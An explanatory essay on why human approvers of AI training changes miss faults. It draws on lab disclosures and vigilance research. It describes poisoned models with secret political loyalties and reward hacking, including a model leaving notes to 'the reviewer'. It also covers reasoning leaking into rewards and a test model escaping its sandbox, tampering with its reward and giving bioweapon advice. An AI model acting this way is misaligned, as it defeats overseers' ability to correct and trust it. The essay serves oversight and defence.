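# Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping in the review of AI training runs

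## What is a training-run approval, and what is it meant to stop?

A training-run approval is a decision by someone at an AI laboratory to let a colleague's change to a model's training take effect. Laboratories build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large general collection. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses, how it writes code, and whether it flatters people. A training run is any job that changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), from an afternoon's experiment to the run that produces a released product.

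OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses the two main methods of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on good responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training code adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. An RL environment is a task and the rules for scoring attempts at it. OpenAI typically tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one updated model and then evaluates that model for launch.

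A training change is a change to any of these parts (data, a reward, an environment, code or settings) that someone submits for approval. An employee submits the change, a second approver (anyone other than the author) agrees, and the job runs. Banks have long used the same arrangement, called four-eyes control, in which two people must approve an action.

### One batch of 20,000 examples

In a hypothetical case, an engineer wants a model to get better at explaining spreadsheet formulas. An older model writes 20,000 questions and answers from prompts the engineer drafted, and a script removes duplicates and broken answers. The engineer uploads the file, adds one line to the settings of the next fine-tuning run and opens a request for approval. The request page has a title, two sentences of explanation, a chart of rising spreadsheet scores from a small trial run, and the new settings line.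 A colleague reads the page in about a minute and clicks "approve", and the job starts that night.

The colleague has seen almost nothing of the change. That one line points to a file, and if each example runs to 500 words, the file holds ten million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take 667 hours, or about 17 working weeks. Nobody is going to do that. But an approver who wanted to judge the batch, as opposed to the page about the batch, would still have to open quite a lot:

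- A sample of the examples, which the approver draws at random. A sample that the author picked can only show what the author thought worth showing.
- The prompts, and the name of the model that wrote the answers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of how attackers might tamper with AI systems, want laboratories to record which model generated each synthetic example. Their reason is subliminal learning: a model with some trait can pass it on through data that has nothing to do with the trait, if the teacher and the student descend from the same base model.
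- The filtering script, with a count of what it removed.
- The settings of the run: how many times it will repeat the batch, at what point in training, and alongside which other data.
- A fingerprint of the file, which is a short code that changes if a single character changes. Without one, the approver cannot know that the job will read the same file.
- The trial run's results on behaviour that the author was not trying to change.

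For a new reward the approver also needs the scoring code and the exact text that the code receives.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) gives proportions of poisoned data that help in working out how many examples an approver should sample. It describes three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, trained to urge users towards extreme and harmful acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions, and to act as ordinary assistants otherwise. The poisoned share of the training data ranged from 12.5% down to 3.125%. At the lowest share, the spreadsheet batch would contain 625 poisoned examples. An approver who opens 20 examples at random has a 53% chance of seeing none of them, and one who opens 100 has a 4% chance. This is encouraging, but only if the approver would recognise a poisoned example on sight.

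An independent check also has to start from the original source, before the approver has seen the first person's result. Reading "spot-checked, looks clean" first primes the approver, and the usual request page makes this easy to do by putting the author's summary at the top.

### Rubber stamps and their lookalikes

Rubber-stamping is approving something without examining it closely enough to find a fault in it. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that this is happening. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too.

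Two other quantities tell the careful reader from the careless one. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a fault, and the miss rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer approves. Suppose one batch in a hundred is faulty. An approver who says yes to everything will be right 99% of the time, with a miss rate of 100%. The approval log will look perfectly healthy, because nobody knows which of the approved batches were the bad ones. (A laboratory can find out by planting a seeded fault, a known fault that it puts in the queue to see whether reviewers find it.)

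Approval fatigue, one cause of rubber-stamping, is the decline in scrutiny as one person handles many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for what happens when users, after enough clicking, "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Rubber-stamping can also happen without fatigue, as when someone in a hurry or in awe of the author approves the first request of the day without checking it.

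Collusion differs from fatigue because a colluding approver knows what is wrong and approves anyway. The approver may have read every line, and a lighter workload would not change the decision.

An approver can also review a run carefully and still miss a fault because they lack the skill or information to see it. An error at Anthropic shows how this can happen. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic tries to keep this text from affecting the reward, since a model that earns or loses reward for its reasoning may learn to hide it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models.

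A critical post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, argues that an inspector could probably have caught this by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received, provided someone had told the inspector that reasoning must not appear there. The sampling part of the argument is sound, since 100 random samples would miss a fault in 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries. The post describes its own account of what went wrong inside the company as wild speculation, but it does identify a failure that more diligence would not fix. Even with the reasoning on the screen, an approver who did not know the rule would have had no reason to object.

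From outside, a tired reviewer's mistake can look identical to a careful reviewer's misjudgment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about RL environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewers were tired or had looked properly and misjudged. The cause matters because a tired reviewer needs fewer warnings, while an uninformed one needs better explanations of them. Anthropic's response is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning and to work on the precision of the system that raises them, which partly addresses both needs.

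### Mistakes

A laboratory has two reasons to want a second person's agreement. The everyday one is that people make mistakes.

Checking each change could have caught the chain-of-thought error, because the fault was in particular environments. This kind of check is much less suited to problems like OpenAI's sycophancy episode of April 2025. The company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

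Even an approver with unlimited time to examine the ratings change would have found a sensible proposal with good test results, because the fault came from its combination with other changes. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the finished model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the measurements and the trial users' responses were positive. So the review failed later, when the company decided to launch, and inattention was not the cause.

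### Insiders

The other reason is that an employee might alter a model on purpose. The most serious case is a secret loyalty, where someone trains a model to covertly serve the interests of one person or group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI. They compare a secretly loyal model to a spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. They fear that such models could pass the loyalty on to the models they help build, until it reaches the systems used by governments and armed forces.

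They regard senior executives as the most likely culprits. In April 2025 they thought it would be very hard to secretly build a loyalty into a prominent model, because the job took so much technical work that many people had to be involved. They expect it to become easier once AI systems do most of the research, since an executive could then order those systems to do the work without involving colleagues who might object.

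Banerjee and Aarne approach the insider threat from the technical side, sorting hidden changes to a model's behaviour by sophistication. Systematic political bias is fairly easy to find because it appears whenever someone asks about politics. A basic backdoor stays dormant until a trigger phrase or situation appears. A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger, because the model itself looks for ways to advance its master's interests. They judged that current models lacked the abilities this requires but might acquire them soon. The Qwen models that favour one politician fall in between, as an example of a narrow loyalty.

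An attacker can plant any of these by poisoning either stage of training. Outsiders can poison pretraining data because much of it comes from the public internet, but they cannot control which of their documents pass the filters. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually requires inside access. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne think laboratories probably vet post-training data less strictly than pretraining data. The spreadsheet batch is the kind of data they are concerned about.

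The insiders are either executives or junior researchers and engineers. Executives often have the authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review itself. Junior researchers and engineers lack that power, but they have direct access to data, training pipelines and weights. They are also much less visible than executives, so fewer people notice what they do.

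A rule requiring two approvers works much better against a junior employee than against an executive, because it removes the power to act alone, which is most of the power a junior insider has. An executive can pressure the approver or have the rule waived for an urgent run. Forethought therefore insists that security must hold against even the most senior people, with different teams in charge of different stages and several people reviewing all the code. Similarly, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

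An insider can also get around the rule without an accomplice or seniority, because an approval covers only what somebody submits. If a run can read data that never went through a request, the insider can simply skip the request. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, therefore includes tamper-proof tracking of all training data among the measures its author hopes laboratories will adopt. The author suspects that frontier companies do not yet have such tracking, and that they cannot even reliably stop someone from swapping a deployed model for another. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, an insider at one of these companies could bypass the approval queue.

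Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely and attacks by nation-states more likely, though they note that the categories overlap because intelligence services recruit employees. In their real-world example of poisoning, an outside security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories on which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained. Concern about insiders rests more on their access and motive than on recorded incidents.

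### The record and the deterrent

An approval can be useful even when the approver finds nothing, since it does two further jobs.

One purpose of approval is accountability. A request records who wrote the change, who approved it, the date and what the change contained. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise every change to a dataset, and a log of every filter and transformation, so that investigators can trace poisoned data back to the step where it entered. For a release, they would also log who approved it, what testing was done and how the model was meant to behave. Such a record also helps with honest mistakes, because when a model starts to misbehave, the team can see what went into it that month and whom to ask.

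The other is deterrence. An insider who must submit the poisoned batch under their own name, to a colleague who might open the file, takes a risk that an insider with free access to the data does not. A record also makes the threat of prosecution more credible, though the law is not fully settled. Banerjee and Aarne think the American economic espionage statute clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the computer fraud statute, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested it on employees who misused legitimate access.

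Forethought argues more broadly that many people who would seize power might do so only if they had an easy chance, so removing easy chances could prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could still get past the control. This is a conjecture about motives with no data behind it, but it explains why an imperfect control might be worth having.

How much an approval deters an insider depends on how likely the insider thinks discovery is. Rubber-stamping seriously weakens that deterrent, because an employee who has submitted two hundred changes and had each one approved within a minute knows that the second approver isn't reading them, even if an outsider might assume otherwise.

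## How much is there to review at an AI laboratory, and has review kept up?

No AI laboratory publishes how many training changes it approves in a day or how long its approvers spend on each one, but indirect evidence from three companies gives a rough sense of scale. Meta and ByteDance have published counts of the jobs on their clusters, ByteDance has also counted how often its engineers stop a run to alter it, and Anthropic has disclosed how fast its code is growing.

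### Jobs, restarts and changes

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) gives an older count from Meta, based on eleven months of records from two research clusters with 24,000 GPUs, the chips on which models train. Users submitted an average of 7,200 jobs a day to the larger cluster and 4,400 to the smaller one. More recent counts from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, are similar. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) reports over 28,000 jobs in a week on one of the company's clusters, or over 4,000 a day. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 778,135 language-model training jobs in three months, or about 8,500 a day.

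If a second person had to spend 15 minutes on each of the 7,200 daily jobs at Meta's larger cluster, the work would take 1,800 hours a day and occupy 225 people full time. Nobody proposes this, and job counts overstate what needs approval anyway. A researcher who tries one new reward at ten different settings may start ten jobs for a single change. Most jobs are also small. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used for developing language models, found that small jobs dominated the count while large ones took most of the GPU time. At Meta, jobs on 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of the total. (Size is a poor guide to harm, though. Fine-tuning a model on the spreadsheet batch takes far less computing than pretraining it did.)

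The nearest published proxy for the number of training changes is a count of manual restarts, in which engineers stop a job to adjust its code or data. Wan and colleagues recorded 9,582 in their three months, or about 105 a day. Most were meant to speed up training or test a new configuration. A change that only speeds up the same computation shouldn't affect what the model learns, but an approver would still have to look at it to confirm that it does nothing else.

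The count also excludes changes that arrive with a new job, as the spreadsheet batch would, and code changes that ByteDance's system holds back until a failure forces a restart. Given these omissions, I think the true number of training changes is well above 105 a day, but I can't tell from the data how far above.

Large runs can change very quickly. Li and colleagues describe a job on 4,864 GPUs that went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging, and six further updates without a full restart. Counting only the debugging startups and the updates, engineers may have changed the run about once every 80 minutes. If a debugging restart has to wait for approval, nearly 5,000 GPUs can sit idle. Post-training changes just as quickly. Several teams may try different strategies on the same base model, and a team whose idea brings no quick improvement drops it and starts on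 the next.

### Code and transcripts

Rewards and environments consist largely of code, and AI models now write most of the code at Anthropic. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Clinton writes that once most developers were running several AI agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review code. Anthropic now reserves human review for regulated or critical code and has AI agents check the rest.

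A much larger figure comes from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, which reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that Anthropic had told the US securities regulator that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The two multiples have different baselines, so they don't necessarily conflict. If a reviewer spent 45 minutes on a colleague's daily output in 2024, a reviewer with the same 45 minutes today would have about a minute for the same amount of code.

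Much of this code has nothing to do with training, and Anthropic doesn't say how much does, so the figures can't be converted into a number of training changes. They do show how quickly the amount of work to review can outgrow the number of reviewers.

The transcripts that models produce are even harder for people to review in full. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes searching about 481 million of them, including transcripts from RL environments, for signs that a model had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Spending one minute on each of those would take a person about 77 years of full-time work.

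Anthropic widened the search because an earlier one, over roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed an incident. The blogger thezvi had already questioned in *Anthropic Risk Report* whether the company would notice a serious problem, because it found the original incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Those incidents happened in evaluations, so no training approval failed, but they suggest that a laboratory can't count on spotting later what its approvers missed.

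### Ninety seconds each

Suppose researchers at a laboratory submit 400 training changes a day and a decent review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every change properly would take 100 hours a day. If the laboratory has five approvers who can each spare two hours a day from their own research, they have ten hours in total, or 90 seconds per change.

At 250 words a minute, an approver with fifteen minutes could read seven of the 500-word examples in the spreadsheet batch. If one example in 32 were poisoned, the lowest share in the experiments with Qwen, an approver who read seven at random would have only a 20% chance of seeing a poisoned one. In 90 seconds, the approver could not finish a single example.

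If the five approvers reviewed each change properly, taking 15 minutes, they would get through 40 changes a day. By the end of a five-day week, 1,800 changes would be waiting, each holding up a colleague who wants to start a job. To review every change at that pace, the laboratory would need 50 approvers.

The result depends on the number of changes, which is a guess. With 105 a day, the rate of manual restarts at ByteDance, the same five people would have almost six minutes for each, which is much better than 90 seconds but well short of 15 minutes. A laboratory could also cut the load by exempting harmless changes or approving related ones together, provided it can tell which changes are harmless.

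### Anthropic's month without changes

Anthropic has published a detailed account of how its own review fell behind. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended toward reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic didn't detect this until late in training. It then expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every RL environment, before and during training runs. A person had to decide whether each environment the system flagged had been flagged correctly.

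Some faults still reached the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a copy of the model from before it learned these habits, and changed the environments.

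By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. The people who had to rule on each flag were part of the bottleneck. The company had also discovered that some runs were training on the model's written reasoning. While tracing this to several misconfigurations, it found other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

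In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and every reward and environment now has to follow an agreed specification. Environment owners tested and repaired their work during the freeze. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process from scratch, and each repaired environment had to be certified again before it could enter another training run.

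During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production environments as faulty. Some allowed reward hacking, while others were misconfigured or set tasks that didn't work. Anthropic returned them to the training mix only once they were fixed. Any earlier review had not kept these environments out of the mix. Anthropic doesn't break the 10% down by severity, and some of the faults may have been trivial. But if one environment in ten is faulty, someone who approves 20 of them unread has an 88% chance of approving at least one faulty one.

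Under the rebuilt process, some environments still stayed in training because reviewers dismissed correct flags, and Anthropic acknowledges that its detection misses others entirely. The company doesn't disclose how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, how many they handled in a day or how long they spent on each.

To find out what such faults can do, the company trained a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or that its reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off computer meant to contain it), attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. A training set made up of known bad environments is much worse than a normal mix that includes a few, so the experiment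 is little help in estimating how much harm each missed fault does. It does show that these faults can make a model behave dangerously as well as waste computing time.

Anthropic has continued to slow down when its checks fall behind. It paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and some environments were still awaiting human review at the end of August. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep pace. A pause in releases doesn't by itself reduce the number of training changes, since a laboratory can keep training models for its own use.

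All this is good evidence of overloaded review and missed faults, but it doesn't show that any particular approver signed something without reading it. Anthropic also doesn't suggest that anyone planted a fault on purpose.

### Reasoning that reached the reward

The leak of written reasoning is the best-documented fault to have got past a laboratory's checks. It affected about 8% of RL episodes for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic located it in three areas of training: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The company is unsure how much the leak changed the finished model, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. Anthropic had checked its environments before training and had found and fixed numerous problems, but it had not measured how effective the check was.

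The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 also had a separate leak, which affected less than 0.01% of samples but came near the end of training. This repetition is the main complaint in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood argues that the smaller leak should have led Anthropic to rework its process, at least for this kind of fault. It suspects that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure every environment kept the reasoning hidden.

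Redwood thinks the larger leak would have taken a few person-hours to notice, since even a modest random sample would probably have exposed it, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process for catching faulty environments before training. It also proposes an automatic test that replaces only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the reward code has access to the reasoning.

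These estimates benefit from hindsight. Redwood knew which fault to look for, whereas a laboratory has to guard against many faults, including some nobody has thought of yet. But hindsight matters less here than usual, because Anthropic was already trying to avoid this fault and had found one instance of it. Redwood also praises Anthropic for disclosing the leaks, and notes that its safety case didn't rely much on the reasoning being trustworthy, so the incidents may not represent the care Anthropic takes elsewhere.

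Anthropic responded with the April overhaul, which included technical measures to make such leaks less likely. According to a summary by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic's next disclosure, its August 2026 risk report, still estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic aims to bring this below 0.1% with new controls. Since 2.7% is a minimum, the improvement on 8% may be smaller than it looks. The summary also mentions a data bug that taught Mythos 5 some bad behaviours it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic caught the bug during training.

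OpenAI had the same problem, although Redwood Research's post about Anthropic had praised it for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect leaks of reasoning automatically, and found some in past training runs. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses these findings, which OpenAI shared with Redwood before publication. The reasoning had leaked to graders, which are language models that read an attempt and help set its reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader on 1.5% of attempts.

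OpenAI concluded that the leak had probably done little damage. The graders' scores did not measurably change when they could see the reasoning, and the models' scores on a test of how well their reasoning reveals what they are doing stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of the smaller GPT-5.4 Instant without the leak and got a similar result.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. It still worried about rare events. If a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning it, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would necessarily detect the change. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. It could not narrow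 the estimate much, partly because the amount of RL that OpenAI does is a trade secret.

OpenAI used software to find the leak in past runs, and whatever review the graders had gone through had not stopped it. For the question of approvals, this matters more than the damage the leak did. Two competing laboratories made the same mistake, which also counts against blaming one careless employee. Neither company has disclosed who approved the faulty environments or graders, or whether a second person had to approve them, so we can't conclude from the leaks that anyone rubber-stamped them.

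### A prompt change that skipped review

The closest public case to deliberate interference involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

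A prompt is a set of written instructions given to a model before it answers. Changing it doesn't alter the model's weights, so this was not a training run, and the company can undo the change by restoring the old text. The incident was not a case of approval fatigue either, because by xAI's account the change bypassed the review.

xAI promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's prompts so that anyone could inspect them. Publication works well for a page or two of instructions. It would do much less for a batch of 20,000 training examples, which outsiders would have no more time to read than the approver did.

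## Why does a person who approves requests all day stop reading them?

People approve some requests without reading them because they are overworked, but they also stop reading when they have time to spare. Psychologists have studied why for decades, mostly with people who watch dials, screen luggage or read X-rays. No AI laboratory has published a comparable experiment on the people who approve its training changes. The closest is a test Anthropic ran in 2026 on people using its coding agent.

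### One dangerous command per session

In manual mode, the default on most plans until August 2026, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command. To measure how often people refuse a clearly dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show such a command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

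Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which an AI classifier judges each command in the user's place, and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had blocked. The testers and the classifier both allowed 110 commands.

People also did worse as the sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of this decline, but most of the failure was there from the beginning, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

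The decline is a little uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show each tester the command. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were mainly the fastest clickers, the late group may have been careless from the start.

The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. An engineer at a laboratory has more to lose. Anthropic had a product to promote, since it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. In an earlier, much smaller test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%, and Anthropic warned that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes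 systems.

Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work. Even with this evidence, 13.6% isn't a usable estimate for training changes, which reach the approver with a page of explanation and a colleague's name on them.

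### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users scrutinise plans and click through prompts by reflex. That's plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, while few people have strong views on a routine step such as listing the files in a folder.

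The approval rate alone can't show how well someone is reviewing. If one command in a hundred is dangerous and nobody blocks a safe one, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands, and a reviewer as poor as Anthropic's testers would approve 99.86%. Ordinary differences in how cautious people are with harmless commands would easily hide that gap.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Permission prompts seem likely to produce it because they look alike, they interrupt something the user wants to finish, and the right answer is nearly always yes. After a few hundred prompts, clicking "approve" can become an automatic part of running a command. Plans differ from one another, which may be another reason people still read them.

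Users' settings are better evidence of habituation than the approval rate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

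Many of these people had probably judged, sensibly, that the prompts weren't worth their time. An approver at a laboratory usually can't switch the requests off, but can do something similar by deciding each one from only its title and the author's name.

### Attention over a long watch

The oldest line of research concerns time on task. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for occasional brief signals, such as a double step in the movement of a clock-like pointer. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of work that followed. Mackworth found that people detected fewer signals as the watch went on, with a robust decline after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A telephone call, a half-hour break or information about how well they were doing could reduce or remove it. Urging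 people to pay special attention had no effect, which suggests that a memo asking approvers to be more careful may not help.

The decline can also come sooner. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a study of ways to detect fading attention from brain activity, reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. Newer experiments support Mackworth's finding about feedback. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that, in an 18-minute task, people who got regular feedback on their performance lost less than half as much of their ability to tell signals from non-signals as people who did not.

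Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think attention runs out with use, while others think people keep weighing the task against other uses of their minds (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). In recent experiments in that collection, motivation and interest in the task slowed the decline, which supports the second view. Klein and Feltmate use an analysis of 30 published studies to examine another possible cause, that people begin by expecting more signals than there are and report fewer as they learn the true rate. An approver who finds nothing wrong in their first fifty requests may adjust in the same way.

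Most of this research applies only loosely to training approvals. Mackworth's subjects missed a signal for good if they weren't looking when it appeared, whereas a request stays on the screen until someone deals with it. Researchers who approve a colleague's change between their own experiments also get breaks from the task, which his subjects did not. Time on task is therefore probably a minor cause of missed faults at a laboratory, unless one person reviews the whole queue in one sitting.

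### Rare faults

People miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew psychologists' attention to this. In a typical experiment, participants look at screens of scattered letters and say whether there is a T among the Ls. The experimenter changes only the prevalence, which is the share of screens with a T. When Ts are rare, people miss a much larger share of those that appear. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, miss rates rose from around 10% to 30% or 40% when only prevalence changed.

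A person looking for a T among Ls may miss it because they can't tell the two apart, which psychologists call low sensitivity, or because they demand more evidence before reporting something T-like, which they call a conservative criterion. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets and one in which about half the screens had a target. When targets were rare, the criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards "nothing there", a very large shift, while sensitivity didn't reliably change. According to a leading theory, people also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. If reviewers behave the same way, they may notice an odd line in the scoring code for a new reward and explain it away, or close the file before they reach it.

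Radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices did. The shift was larger when the gap in prevalence was larger. A time limit made no reliable difference, so the effect doesn't depend on hurry.

The meta-analysis probably overstates the effect to some degree. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every screen whether they had been right, because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Approvers rarely get such feedback. (This doesn't contradict the vigilance research, where feedback helped people stay engaged, but it does mean that telling an approver "correct, nothing wrong" four hundred times could backfire.)

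The best evidence that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 existing mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing the added cases. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

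The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the second was plainly an experiment and no patient depended on the results. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful in the second setting. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 50 cancers, but the direction of the difference matches the laboratory results.

Boredom may account for much of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 screens each for a coloured T. After a quarter of the screens, they asked participants whether they had just been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and in several of the analyses minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once the researchers took mind wandering into account, how often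 targets appeared added little to their predictions. This surprised them, and they do not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect.

In their experiment, when there was no target, people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to answer than people who were concentrating. The time an approver spends on a page may therefore be a poor way to spot rubber-stamping.

Slowing people down doesn't solve the problem either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed. Making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate the effect. Using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at did not reduce it. Filming them didn't reduce it either, though it improved detection overall. Mixing in extra targets planted by the experimenters did work in the paper's own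 experiments.

Nearly all these people were searching pictures for something they could recognise at a glance. Judging a batch of training data or a piece of scoring code also takes reasoning, and nobody knows how large the effect is in that kind of work.

### Tampering is the worst case

Accidental faults in training may not be rare enough for the effect to be at its strongest. During its freeze in April 2026, Anthropic found problems in over 10% of its production environments, which is about the share of screens with a T in the low-prevalence half of the mind-wandering experiment. Deliberate tampering could be much rarer. A laboratory that makes 400 training changes a day makes about 100,000 in a working year. If an insider tampers with one of them, the prevalence is 0.001%.

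No experiment has tested a rate that low. The closest is *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game where players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A tampered change in the example above would be at least a hundred times rarer than the 0.15% cut-off.

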